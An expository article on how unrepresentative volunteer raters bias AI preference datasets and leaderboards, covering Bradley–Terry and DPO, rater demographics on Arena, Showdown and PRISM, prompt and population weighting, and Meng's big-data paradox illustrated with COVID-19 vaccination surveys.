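# Correcting unrepresentative volunteer populations in preference datasets

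## What are preference datasets, and who supplies the judgments?

A preference dataset records which of two or more AI responses a person judged better. Developers train language models on these records, and leaderboards rank models by them. Nearly all of the people who supply the judgments, called raters, chose to take part. Survey statisticians have long known that people who choose to take part may think differently from people who don't. They usually correct for this by weighting, which means counting the judgments of under-represented groups more heavily.

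*Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes one such record. A person asked a question about sports news, and two anonymous chatbots with access to web search answered side by side. One cited Wikipedia, and the other cited a news outlet's sports pages, which had more recent information. The person voted for the second. The dataset contains 12,652 such votes. The researchers do not treat the winning response as the correct one, since only the person who asked knows what the question was for. When three experts re-judged a sample of 100 comparisons, they agreed with the original rater 68 percent of the time, excluding ties, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance. The votes are far from random, but another person would quite often have voted the other way.

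### From votes to training and rankings

The older way to train on preferences uses a reward model. Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues (2023) outline the procedure in *OpenAssistant Conversations*. Developers first fine-tune a language model on example answers that people have written. They then train the reward model, which takes a prompt and a response and returns a number, to give higher numbers to the responses that raters preferred. Finally, the language model writes new responses, which the reward model scores in place of the raters, and developers use reinforcement learning to adjust the language model towards responses with high scores.

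What turns votes into numbers is usually the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each competitor a score and derives the chance of winning from the difference between scores. If response A has score a and response B has score b, then

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a)).

Equal scores give each side an even chance. A lead of 1 gives A about a 73 percent chance, and a lead of 2 about 88 percent. Fitting the model means finding the scores that make the recorded votes most probable.

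Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, trains the language model directly on the votes, without a separate reward model. It starts from two copies of the language model, one frozen and one in training. For each vote, the developer divides the probability that the copy in training gives the preferred response by the probability that the frozen copy gives it, then takes the log. The developer does the same for the rejected response. The first log-ratio minus the second, times a constant, replaces a − b in the formula above. Training then adjusts the model so that the formula assigns a high probability to the votes that raters cast.

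Leaderboards use preference judgments to rank whole models. The *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes one run by Scale AI, a company that supplies training data to AI developers. A person chatting with one model occasionally gets two responses to the same message, one from that model and one from a hidden opponent. The person can choose the left response, the right response, "both good" or "both bad", and either of the last two counts as half a win for each side. Scale AI then fits Bradley–Terry scores to all the comparisons. It also adjusts for style, because raters like long answers. A response 2,000 tokens (word fragments) shorter than its rival won only 20 percent of the time, while one 2,000 tokens longer won 67 percent. The ranking formula accounts for length, formatting and loading time, but not for who the rater is.

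In their basic form, all of these methods give every vote the same weight. Someone who votes fifty times therefore has fifty times the influence of someone who votes once, and people who never vote have none.

### Who the raters are

The best-known open site is Arena, which began as a Berkeley research project called Chatbot Arena. Anyone can type a prompt there and compare two anonymous models. The company, which called itself LMArena in 2025, wrote that it pays nobody for votes and that they come from "intrinsic motivation". It also shares part of the data with model developers, so votes cast for a leaderboard can end up being used in training. The January 2026 press release *LMArena Raises $150 Million* reported more than 5 million monthly users in 150 countries. By the middle of the year, Arena's chief executive, Anastasios Angelopoulos, reported over 10 million monthly visitors and more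 than 82 million votes to date in *$100M in eight months*. Constantin (2026) writes in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* that every major lab uses the site.

Latent Space's *[State of Evals] LMArena's $1.7B Vision*, the notes to a late 2025 podcast interview with Angelopoulos, reports that a quarter of LMArena's users work in software and that half of all users log in. The software figure is almost certainly an estimate, because the other half are anonymous. Even a rough quarter, though, is far above the share of software workers in any general population.

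More than 13,500 unpaid volunteers wrote messages and ranked replies for OpenAssistant, an open-source project from 2023. Other volunteers, playing the role of the assistant, had written most of those replies. The organizers posted a demographic survey on the project's Discord channel and got 270 answers. Of the people who answered, 89.1 percent identified as male, and the median age was 26. Only 2 percent of the volunteers responded, and Kilcher and colleagues expected active contributors to be more likely to reply, so the true share of men could well be lower. Still, for the whole group to have been half male, men would have had to respond at about eight times the rate of everyone else.

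Developers also pay for judgments. Anthropic writes in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 that it engages workers through data work platforms for tasks including "preference selection". Academic researchers often use Prolific, a website where people sign up to take part in studies for money. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues paid their raters there £9 an hour for *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*. Money probably brings in people who would never visit a chatbot leaderboard for fun, but these workers still chose to register and to accept the task.

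Quotas help with some of the resulting imbalance. *Chain of Alignment* (2024) recruited participants through Prolific to match US adults on gender, age and political party. The sample was reasonably balanced on those characteristics, but it was 31 percent Protestant and 6 percent Hispanic, compared with 46 percent and 19 percent of the population. It was also more optimistic about AI than the public, which is a concern when the task is to judge AI.

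Other raters compare responses when a chatbot they are already using asks them to. Showdown works similarly, except that its users are already contributors to Scale AI. According to *How Profession Shapes LLM Usage* (Gu, Jeong and colleagues, 2026), these contributors get free access to a chat application with all the frontier models, for work or private use, and the application periodically asks them to compare responses. They have therefore selected themselves twice, first by becoming contributors and again by answering the request.

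In September 2025, 58.2 percent of Showdown's users were aged 18 to 34 and 7.4 percent were 55 or over. They come mainly from Asia (32.3 percent), North America (25.0 percent) and Europe (20.4 percent).

| Age | Showdown users (worldwide) | *Chain of Alignment* sample (US) | US adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–24 | 23.2% | 11% | 15% |
| 25–34 | 35.0% | 20% | 17% |
| 35–44 | 22.0% | 18% | 16% |
| 45–54 | 12.4% | 16% | 15% |
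| 55 and over | 7.4% | 35% | 37% |

The comparison with US adults is rough, because many of the countries that Showdown draws on have younger populations than the United States. Scale AI also reports that 88.6 percent of its users have a college degree, but that figure includes 32.0 percent in a category that the report's appendix defines as people currently enrolled in college. The remaining 56.6 percent have finished a degree or are in a doctoral or research program, so the users are still highly educated as a group.

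Arena's visitors, Prolific's workers and Showdown's users are all volunteer samples, because they chose to take part and nobody knows what chance any given person had of being included. For a probability sample, the researcher starts with a list that covers the population, such as a register of addresses, and draws from it by a random procedure that gives every member a known, non-zero chance of selection. Those known chances let the statistician correct imbalances. If one group had half the chance of another, counting each of its members twice removes the imbalance on average. Some of the people drawn will refuse, so real surveys also rely partly on volunteers, but the researcher knows who was selected and how many of them are missing. Arena has no such list, and quotas do not create one, because they only control how many people of each sort the researcher accepts from those who signed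 up.

### Where people select themselves

Self-selection happens at several stages before a vote reaches a dataset, starting with who hears about the site. OpenAssistant grew out of the English-speaking open-source machine learning community, and English dominates its data. Spanish is second, which Kilcher and colleagues attribute to publicity from prominent figures in the Spanish-speaking machine learning community.

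Next, people decide whether to join. Arena has few requirements for joining. Showdown admits only verified users with one account each, which excludes people with multiple identities and presumably also some who do not want to be verified.

People who join mostly write their own prompts, and what they ask depends on who they are. Gu and colleagues sorted 583,043 opening prompts from Scale AI's application by the user's profession. Problem solving made up 71 percent of software engineers' prompts, while drafting and refining text made up 32 percent of legal professionals' prompts. An automatic classifier rated 61.2 percent of healthcare professionals' medical prompts as highly difficult. If few doctors join a site, the data will lack hard clinical questions as well as doctors' opinions of the answers.

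Users also decide whether to compare models at all. On Arena, people can chat directly with a model of their choice, and only votes in the anonymous "battle" mode count towards the leaderboard. Showdown's users can opt out of comparisons altogether or skip a single one. Scale AI sensibly offers the skip before any response appears, so that nobody can skip because of the responses themselves. But people can still skip because they are in a hurry or care little which model is better.

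Arena has less protection at the moment of voting. Its visitors see both responses and may then leave without choosing, and LMArena told them there was no pressure to vote if they were unsure. In Search Arena, which ran on the same site, Miroyan and colleagues collected about 53 votes for every 100 conversations. If the undecided leave more often, the votes will overstate how clearly people prefer one response to another. (Arena's total of 82 million votes against more than 700 million conversations gives no usable response rate, because the conversations include direct chats.)

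Finally, most people do not come back, and those who do can supply a large share of the judgments. *3D Arena* (2025) reports 123,243 votes from 8,096 users of an open site for comparing computer-generated 3D objects. The median user cast 8 votes, and 3.7 percent cast more than 50. Those roughly 300 people account for at least 12 percent of the votes, and the published figures would also allow a share well over half. This casts some doubt on the paper's claim of broad engagement without "super voters". Contributions to Showdown were more evenly spread, with 95.3 percent of comparisons coming from users who made fewer than 20 each. On OpenAssistant, a small number of contributors produced a significant part of the data. It awarded points and ranked contributors daily, weekly and monthly, which probably appealed to some people more than others.

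Researchers sometimes narrow the data further. *Interaction-as-a-Judge* (2026) published 6,858 comparisons of websites that AI models had built for Arena's users. It removed all ties and kept only comparisons where the rater had spent between one and ten minutes trying out the sites. The data therefore leaves out people who judge at a glance or cannot decide, though there are good reasons to distrust a five-second verdict on a website.

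This selection can skew the results because people prefer different responses. Gu and colleagues found that a rater's profession helps predict the outcome of Showdown comparisons, even after adjusting for the topic of the prompt (p < 0.001). With about 100,000 comparisons, even a small difference can be statistically significant, so the p-value alone doesn't show how much profession matters. In coding tasks, though, software engineers rated four versions of Claude 4.5 much higher than raters from other professions did. A site with more engineers among its raters would therefore rank those models higher for coding, even if the models themselves were unchanged.

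Angelopoulos likens taking part in Arena to taking part in a democracy, and calls voting "the mechanism that allows us to represent people". In January 2026 LMArena had described itself as "the voice of humans". The comparison with elections is weaker than it sounds, because an election is decided by those who vote, and nobody has to assume that the people who stayed at home agree with the result. A developer who trains a chatbot for the general public on Arena's votes, or a company that buys the top-ranked model for its staff, has to assume that people who didn't vote would broadly agree with those who did. Can weighting the votes make them representative of people who never voted?

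## Which people and which prompts should the data stand for?

How representative a sample is depends on which population it should stand for and what one wants to know about that population. Arena's voters, for example, may be a fair sample of people who enjoy testing new chatbots but a poor sample of American adults.

With preference data there are two populations to state. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, take a prompt x and two responses y and y′, and define

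P_x(y ≻ y′) = the probability that a rater drawn at random from the target population prefers y to y′.

A separate distribution gives the frequency of each prompt. Averaging the probabilities over this distribution gives one model's overall win rate against another. The votes don't determine the target population or the right mix of prompts, so whoever uses the data has to choose both.

### Whose preferences should count?

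The obvious choice is for the data to represent all adults in a country. Each person counts equally, and statistical offices publish the population figures needed to weight the data. This choice makes the most sense for responses about subjects like abortion or immigration, where a widely used chatbot could influence public debate. But it includes many people who have never used a chatbot and may have no firm opinion about which of two responses is better.

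A product partly determines who its current users are, which is a problem for a developer who prefers to count only them because they are the people who read the responses. If a chatbot explains things badly to older people, many of them will stop using it, and an average over the remaining users will show little dissatisfaction.

Developers can also weight users by how much they use the product, so that each conversation counts equally rather than each person. This suits someone who mainly wants the next response to be good. Caoui (2025) makes a related case in *Estimating Consumer Preferences for LLMs* for taking Arena's volunteers seriously, because they are probably power users, who account for a non-negligible share of consumer use.

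Weighting people by how often they use language models can give a small group much of the influence. When Kirk and colleagues asked PRISM's raters in late 2023 how often they used these models, 7 percent said every day, 21 percent every week and 20 percent every month. If each daily user counts thirty times as much as a monthly user, and each weekly user four times as much, daily users hold two thirds of the three groups' total weight.

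The broadest population the data could stand for is everyone an AI system affects, including people who never use it, such as a patient whose doctor consults a chatbot. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, start from this "stakeholder population" and add that someone else might have to speak for small children and animals. Since nobody can ask all the stakeholders, they suggest selecting a representative subset, as organizers of citizens' assemblies do, or letting stakeholders elect raters or delegate their say to others. The case for including affected people is strong, but there is no register of them. Volunteer data are also of little help, because weighting can only change how much existing votes count. Caoui accepts that Arena's votes carry no information about why some people don't use chatbots.

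The sensible choice depends on what the data are for. A company choosing a model for its staff should want data that represent its staff, weighted by how much each person will use the model. For a developer deciding how a chatbot should discuss religion, all adults or all affected people seem a better target.

Researchers often leave the target vague. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, surveyed 70 works on representing disagreement in AI systems and related topics, up to October 2026. Only 29 met their requirement of stating both what the model should do with disagreement and whose measured judgments define success. They sort the reference populations into three classes:

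- an aggregate population, which the researcher does not divide by place or demographic group (it can be a single country)
- countries and regions, where the researcher compares places or conditions on them
- subgroups, such as women over 65

A national average and an estimate for one age group are different targets, even when they come from the same survey. Estimates for smaller groups can show differences that the average hides, but they are less certain because each group contains fewer people. The scheme does not specify whether a population consists of users or of all adults, and for preference data that choice matters at least as much as the country.

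### Is a matching sample enough for legitimacy?

Critics say that even a dataset that perfectly represented all adults would not make the resulting model legitimate. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) asks what gives anyone the right to set and enforce an AI system's objectives, and argues that treating a well-aligned system as legitimate "mistakes performance for authorization". *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) calls for collective input on objectives and design choices, where raters usually have no say. Kirk and colleagues concede that participation in their own project was "thin", because they could not give raters any power over deployed models and raters do not typically share in the profits.

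*Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) points out that a fair process for gathering the public's views can still produce bad norms, since majorities have endorsed discriminatory ones in the past.

The best reply makes a smaller claim for matching. The philosopher Iason Gabriel argues that AI should follow principles that people widely consider fair. *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024) connects this idea with a process that gives no party an arbitrary advantage. Having the time and inclination to vote on chatbots looks like an arbitrary advantage, and weighting can reduce it. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026) takes roughly this position and proposes selecting or weighting raters to fit population quotas. It expects better matching to improve legitimacy, but calls quotas "imperfect proxies for values".

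According to *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025), those who defend democratic input because it improves outcomes must show that it would leave people better off and that relying on experts could not achieve the same. A weighted estimate doesn't need that argument because it only describes what a population would say. Whether a developer ought to act on the estimate is a separate question, but a developer who claims to follow the public's preferences needs the estimate to be accurate.

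### Win rates, distributions and rankings

The user of the data has to choose a quantity to estimate as well as a population. It could be the average win rate, which is the share of comparisons that a model or response would win if raters and prompts came from their target populations. It could also be the distribution of views, which is how many people hold each opinion, or a ranking, which gives only the order of the models.

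An average can hide how preferences are distributed. A 50 percent win rate could mean that everyone is indifferent, or that half the population strongly prefers each response. In an example from Wu and Bodhwani, two groups are the same size, and 80 percent of the first group choose option A, compared with 20 percent of the second. An AI system that predicts 20 percent for the first group and 80 percent for the second matches the overall average of 50 percent, even though it is off by 60 percentage points for each group.

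Rankings depend on how one combines the votes, even if every member of the population takes part. Conitzer and colleagues illustrate this with 23 voters and three options:

| Number of voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | B | C |
| 4 | A | C | B |
| 9 | B | C | A |
| 4 | C | A | B |
| 2 | C | B | A |

C wins an average of 54 percent of comparisons against the other two options, B wins 52 percent and A wins 43 percent. Yet 13 of the 23 voters prefer B to C. A wins under instant runoff, which eliminates the option with the fewest first choices and transfers its votes.

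The Bradley–Terry model would rank C first. Halpern and colleagues present a proof that, with unlimited data and a free choice of score for each response, the model ranks responses by their average win rate against a randomly chosen alternative. This is a voting rule called the Borda count, which tends to favor responses that most people find acceptable over ones that some love and others hate. Weighting the raters changes how much each person's votes count toward the average, but it doesn't change the rule.

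A biased sample can also distort some quantities more than others. Caoui suspects that Arena's users notice subtle differences in quality that the general public would miss. If that were the only problem, their votes would exaggerate the gaps between models but leave the order intact. But a very small bias can reverse the order of two nearly tied models. Gaps also matter in training, because reinforcement learning can turn a small difference in reward into a large shift in what the model writes.

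### Prompts as a second population

Prompts on a volunteer site can be far from ordinary use. Caoui's data cover 241,768 Arena battles from the summer of 2024 and from April to July 2025, of which 128,850 were in English. Coding made up 13.5 percent of the English battles and maths 7.6 percent, or 21 percent together. On ChatGPT, coding and maths prompts fell from 12 percent to 5.1 percent of conversations between 2024 and 2025.

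To correct this, Caoui uses figures from *How People Use ChatGPT*, a 2025 study by Chatterji and colleagues of about 1.1 million conversations. A simulation first picks a topic at random in proportion to its share on ChatGPT, then picks a random Arena prompt on that topic. On average, this is equivalent to weighting each Arena prompt by its topic's share on ChatGPT divided by that topic's share on Arena. The weights below follow from the published shares, after leaving out multimedia and "other" prompts and rescaling the remaining topics to 100 percent.

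| Topic | Arena, English battles | ChatGPT conversations | Implied weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practical guidance | 14.7% | 28.3% | 2.0 |
| Writing | 18.6% | 28.1% | 1.6 |
| Casual conversation | 4.1% | 4.3% | 1.1 |
| Information seeking | 36.9% | 21.3% | 0.6 |
| Maths | 7.6% | 3.0% | 0.4 |
| Coding | 13.5% | 4.6% | 0.4 |

A request for practical guidance therefore counts about five times as much as a coding prompt. This weighting can change which model looks best. In Caoui's estimates, high scores on coding benchmarks helped a model on coding and maths prompts but hurt it on at least half of the prompts for writing, casual conversation and information seeking.

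Even for prompts, the correction assumes that an Arena coding question resembles a ChatGPT coding question, though Arena's users may well set harder ones to test the models. The mix of prompts also changes quickly. On Arena itself, maths and coding fell from 25 to 17 percent of English battles between the two periods. The ChatGPT figures count conversations, so heavy users influence the target more than light users.

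Caoui can't do the same for people, because the Arena records contain an anonymous user identifier, the two models, the vote and the conversation, but no age, education or profession. The simulated public therefore asks ChatGPT's mix of questions but judges the answers with the tastes of Arena's users, whom Caoui describes as researchers, engineers and technically engaged early adopters.

Whether the choice of people or the choice of prompts matters more depends on what people are judging. Caoui fitted a statistical model to 85,257 battles that lets the value of each feature vary both between prompts and between users. The value of a model's coding ability varied mostly with the prompt, with a standard deviation of about 0.15 to 0.18 between prompts on the same topic and only 0.03 between users. For bold text, the standard deviation was below 0.1 between prompts and about 0.6 between users.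 Reweighting prompts should therefore correct a good part of the error about which model is most capable, but much less of the error about style, where the choice of people matters more. The split between prompts and users is somewhat uncertain because the 2025 data identify users only within a session and can't separate a lasting taste from a passing one.

### How PRISM varied the people

For PRISM, Kirk and colleagues collected a detailed profile of each rater, which Arena lacks. They recruited 1,500 people, born in 75 countries, in November and December 2023, and 1,396 of them went on to hold 8,011 conversations with chatbots. Each was supposed to hold six: two about anything, two about something important to them and two about something controversial in their community. Up to four of 21 models answered the opening prompt, and the rater scored each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to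 "Perfect". The highest-scoring model then continued the conversation.

The project included UK and US samples that Prolific matched to the census on age, ethnicity and gender. The researchers aimed for 300 people in each and ended up with 386 and 341. Among the people with usable data, the UK sample was fairly close to the census, but the US sample had too many white and middle-aged people. Dropping some people from over-represented groups left 243 in the UK and 230 in the US, and brought the groups' shares within about 7 percentage points of the census.

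They could not fix everything this way. There were no Asian women aged 45 to 54 to draw on, for example, and each person they dropped made the sample less reliable on characteristics that the matching ignored. The full dataset has wider gaps. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), which reuses PRISM, notes that PRISM's raters are English-speaking crowdworkers and that their home countries include only one in Africa.

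Kirk and colleagues examined who raises which topics. An algorithm sorted 70 percent of the opening prompts into 22 topics. The researchers tested whether gender, age, ethnicity, religion and region of birth predicted a rater's choice of topic, after adjusting for the type of conversation. Eleven percent of the coefficients were significant, compared with about 1 percent expected by chance. Older people talked more about elections and travel, women and non-binary people talked more about gender and LGBTQ+ issues than men did, and people born in the US asked about abortion more than people from any other region. Still, most small clusters of similar prompts came from a mixed group of people.

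Next they ranked the models separately for different prompts and regions. The open model Zephyr 7B did well in conversations about controversial topics but not in unguided ones, while Claude 2 showed the opposite pattern. Compared with the overall ranking, Google's PaLM 2 fell four places among US raters, and Mistral 7B rose seven places among African raters. Some of these differences are probably noise, since even random samples of 100 raters produced quite different rankings.

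The last experiment tested whether the choice of raters affects everyone else. The researchers repeatedly drew a panel of raters, picked the model it scored highest on average, and measured how well that model suited the whole national sample and groups within it. Some panels were random draws of 10, 20, 50 or 100 people from the representative sample. Others were 100 men, 100 white people or 100 people aged 45 or over.

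Smaller panels were more likely to pick a model that suited the population badly. In the US, panels of men made worse choices for the population than representative panels of the same size. Panels of white raters did better than representative ones for the population as a whole, but left non-white people worse off. The population here was itself a sample with too many white people, which may partly explain this result. Someone who had defined the target as the average American would have preferred the white panel. No model pleased everyone. When the most popular model in the US appeared alongside three others, raters chose it 45 percent of the time, compared with the 25 percent expected by chance.

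### When taste and topic are mixed up

In both PRISM and Arena, raters judge responses to their own prompts, which makes differences between groups hard to interpret. Suppose that model A beats model B in 60 percent of comparisons about travel and 40 percent of comparisons about coding, whatever the rater's age. Suppose also that older raters ask about travel 80 percent of the time and coding 20 percent, and younger raters do the reverse. Model A then wins 56 percent of the older raters' votes (0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 40) and 44 percent of the younger raters' votes. This 12-point gap comes entirely from what each group asks about, though it could be mistaken for a difference in taste.

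Whether this does harm depends on the target. If the aim is to learn how satisfied the public would be with answers to its own questions, weighting by age works well here, because it gives more weight to older people's questions as well as their opinions. But for a company whose staff ask only about coding, the right figure for model A is 40 percent, and giving older raters more weight moves the estimate away from that, towards 56 percent.

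Adjusting people and prompts separately isn't enough in general, because the correction requires knowing how often each kind of person asks each kind of question. In the simulation, Caoui assumes for convenience that every user has the same mix of prompts.

The confusion can also mislead a reward model. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) gives the example of medical experts, who ask about niche topics and also like detailed answers full of jargon. A reward model trained on their votes could learn to favor jargon in answers to such questions, even when a patient asks them.

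They studied the problem using a public dataset in which some comparisons reward helpfulness and others harmlessness. They added synthetic labels for how a rater concerned with helpfulness would judge the harmlessness prompts, and the reverse, because the dataset lacked these. They then varied how often a rater's concern matched the type of prompt in the training data. When the two always matched, all three reward models predicted less than 55 percent of preferences correctly on mismatched cases, where guessing would get 50 percent. Accuracy rose as the training data included more mismatches, and a training method that discouraged the model from using the prompt type as a shortcut also helped.

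PRISM offers some evidence that people's tastes differ even on the same topic. Kirk and colleagues found that preferences differed within groups of nearly identical prompts from different people. One such group, around "Does God exist?", included seven religious and seven irreligious raters. But they caution that they can't cleanly separate the effect of a rater's taste from the effects of the topic, which models answered, and randomness in the responses.

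Kobalczyk and van der Schaar recommend assigning prompts and responses at random to a representative group of raters. Raters of every age would then judge the same mix of questions, so any remaining difference between age groups could not come from the topics. The drawback is that raters would judge answers to questions they had never asked. The experts who re-judged Search Arena's comparisons were in the same position, and they often disagreed with the original rater.

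## How does self-selection bias the result, and why does more data not help?

Selection bias arises when people who hold one view are more likely to take part than people who hold another. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, quantifies the resulting error by splitting the error of a sample average into three factors. The split is pure algebra, so it holds for any dataset, whether its members volunteered or were drawn at random.

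Take a population of N people who all compare the same two models, A and B. Let Y be 1 for a person who prefers A and 0 for a person who prefers B. Let R be 1 for a person whose vote is in the dataset and 0 for everyone else. If n people each cast one vote, the average of R over the population is f = n/N, the share that took part.

A's share of the votes is the number of people who prefer A and took part, divided by the number who took part. Dividing both numbers by N gives

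share of votes for A = mean(R × Y) / f.

Subtracting the true share, which is the mean of Y over the whole population, leaves the error:

error = [mean(R × Y) − f × mean(Y)] / f.

The expression in square brackets is the covariance of R and Y. A covariance equals the correlation between two quantities, here ρ, times their standard deviations. The standard deviation of Y is σ. Because R is always 0 or 1, its standard deviation is √(f(1 − f)). Putting these in and dividing by f gives Meng's identity:

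error = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ.

The first factor, ρ, is positive if A's supporters are more likely to take part and zero if taking part is unrelated to the preference. With random selection from a population of a billion, ρ would typically be around 0.00003. The votes alone aren't enough to calculate ρ, because they come only from people who took part. Calculating it requires an outside figure, such as an election result, but one can also try a range of plausible values.

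The second factor shrinks slowly as the data cover more of the population, and reaches zero when they cover everyone. Meng gives the example of a dataset with half of all eligible US voters, or about 115 million people. With a ρ of 0.05, its average is no more accurate than that of a random sample of 400.

The spread of judgments, σ, is 0.5 when people are evenly split, 0.3 when 90 percent agree, and zero when everyone agrees. Unrepresentative raters therefore do little harm on questions where nearly everyone would vote the same way.

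### One million raters out of a billion users

Suppose one million of the world's billion AI users vote, so that f = 0.001. Users are evenly split between A and B, and ρ is 0.005. Then

error = 0.005 × 31.6 × 0.5 = 0.079.

A gets 57.9 percent of the votes instead of 50. A random sample of about 40 people would typically be off by the same amount, so the effective sample size, counting bias as well as variance, is about 40. On the chess rating scale, where a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds, A would appear 55 points ahead of an equally popular model.

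A correlation of 0.005 matters when so few people take part. It means 579,000 of A's 500 million supporters voted, compared with 421,000 of B's, so A's supporters were almost 1.4 times as likely to vote. Even if every voter had preferred A, ρ would have been only 0.032.

Meng found a correlation of about this size for Trump supporters in a large survey of the 2016 US election. In polls covering 1 percent of eligible voters, or 2.3 million people, that correlation means Trump supporters were roughly a tenth less likely to respond, and it reduces the effective sample size to about 400. If the gap among AI users were also a tenth, the error in the example would be 2.5 points and the effective sample size would be 400 rather than 40. Nobody has measured which figure is more accurate for preference data, so the 40 is only an illustration.

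There is reason to doubt that ρ is zero. *compar:IA* (2026), which describes the French government's site for comparing chatbots, reports that the site's users tend to be people already interested in AI or digital tools, and that their preferences may not hold for people with lower digital literacy.

### Why the bias stays while the interval shrinks

Collecting more votes reduces the bias only if the new votes come from a different mix of people. Suppose the site attracts ten million voters through the same channels, and A's supporters are still almost 1.4 times as likely to vote. A still gets 57.9 percent. In the identity, a larger f would reduce the error if ρ stayed the same, but ρ rises from 0.005 to 0.016, which exactly offsets the increase in f.

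As votes accumulate, the usual 95 percent confidence interval narrows. It extends about two standard errors on either side of the estimate, and the standard error falls in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of votes. The formula accounts for random sampling error but not for who chose to vote.

| Votes | Typical 95% interval for A | Chance that the interval contains the true 50% |
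|---|---|---|
| 100 | 48.2% to 67.6% | 64% |
| 400 | 53.1% to 62.7% | 11% |
| 1,000 | 54.8% to 61.0% | 0.1% |
| 1,000,000 | 57.8% to 58.0% | practically zero |

Meng calls this the Big Data Paradox: "The bigger the data, the surer we fool ourselves."

### Three surveys with a known answer

Large surveys can rarely be checked against an official count, but the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) kept one for COVID-19 vaccinations. *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared three online surveys with the official share of US adults who had received a first dose between January and May 2021.

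| | Delphi–Facebook | Census Household Pulse | Axios–Ipsos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responses | about 250,000 a week | about 75,000 every two weeks | about 1,000 per wave |
| Source of respondents | active Facebook users | households with a known phone number or email address | panel recruited by mail from a list of addresses |
| Weighted on | age, gender, state and some unnamed attributes of Facebook users | age, sex, state, education, race or ethnicity, household size | age, gender, race, education, region, metropolitan status, income, and party in 6 of 11 waves |
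| Overestimate in mid-May | 17 points | 14 points | 4.2 points |

If the CDC's count was off by 5 percent, the errors could be 14 to 20 points for Delphi–Facebook, 11 to 17 for Household Pulse and 1 to 7 for Axios–Ipsos, but the surveys would still rank in the same order. The Axios–Ipsos confidence intervals contained the official figure in 10 of 11 waves, while those of the two large surveys almost always missed it. After accounting for bias, Delphi–Facebook's effective sample size was below 10 in April, and Household Pulse's was more than 99 percent smaller than its actual sample size by May.

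All three surveys started with some form of random selection. Facebook invited a random sample of its users each day, and the Census Bureau invited a random sample of households. People could ignore either invitation, and both lists left out some adults. Ipsos gave tablets and internet access to panel members who had neither, and about half the people it invited to each wave responded.

Weighting explains part of the difference. Delphi–Facebook did not weight on education, and people with no more than a high school education made up 21 percent of its weighted sample in March, compared with 39 percent of adults. These people were less likely to be vaccinated. But Household Pulse did weight on education and race, and its estimate was still far off. Bradley and colleagues suspect that both large surveys had too few rural residents and the wrong mix of political views.

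Reweighting one Axios–Ipsos wave using only age and gender, much as Delphi–Facebook did, increased its overestimate by 1 point, to 2 points. Delphi–Facebook's overestimate was 11 points at the time, so careful recruitment seems to have mattered more than the choice of weighting variables. Two of the three other small or medium-sized online surveys checked also missed the official figure, so a small sample did not guarantee accuracy.

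Bradley and colleagues write that small biases "are compounded as sample size increases", meaning that bias makes up a larger share of the total error. The bias itself does not grow if the larger sample is recruited in the same way, and in the voting example above it is 7.9 points in every row. The mean squared error is the variance plus the square of the bias, and the squared bias accounts for about 72 percent of it with 100 votes and nearly all of it with a million.

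Some of the survey error may not come from selection. Reinhart and Tibshirani (2021), in *Big data, big problems*, point out that the surveys worded their questions differently. The two large ones asked people directly whether they had been vaccinated. Axios–Ipsos asked whether they knew anyone who had, with "Yes, I have received the vaccine" as one of the answers. Unvaccinated people may have found it easier to be honest when they could say yes on behalf of a relative. Meng's identity assumes that the recorded answers are true, so a ρ calculated from the total error includes the effect of false answers as well as selection.

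ρ is also a poor guide to which survey has the larger error. *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* (Yang, Dempsey and colleagues, 2024) studied the Indian version of the Facebook survey. Its median ρ was 0.0040, about half the US value of 0.0079, yet its median error was 39 points, compared with 13 in the United States. The Indian survey had far fewer respondents in a much larger population, so the second factor in the identity was nearly seven times as large.

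### When does a comparison cancel the bias?

Reinhart and Tibshirani, who helped design and run the Facebook survey, replied to an early draft of Bradley and colleagues' paper that the survey was meant to follow trends and compare places. If the estimate for every state is too high by a similar amount, the ranking of states can still be right. In late March the survey's ranking agreed poorly with the official one, but vaccination rates then differed little between states. They calculated that a random sample would have needed nearly 4,000 people to rank the states as well. By early May, when vaccination rates differed more between states, the rank correlation with the official figures was about 0.8.

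Yang and colleagues calculated separate effective sample sizes for different uses of the US survey. The median was 15 for the overall vaccination rate and 10,113 for the change from one week to the next. It was 1,999 for the difference between women and men, compared with 7 for the overall rate among the same respondents.

These comparisons were much better but still biased. The survey put the gap between women and men at 5 points when it was 7. It also typically overstated weekly changes by 0.7 points, and these errors added up. From February to mid-May, the official rate rose from 16 to 62 percent, while the survey's estimate rose from 21 to 77 percent. This partly reconciles the two sides. Bradley and colleagues are right that the survey exaggerated the trend, by about a fifth, and the survey's operators are right that a random sample of 15 or 20 people could not have tracked it nearly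 as well.

A preference vote compares two responses, so some biases cancel without any statistical correction. If volunteers are harsher critics than the public, they are harsher on both responses and may still choose the one the public would.

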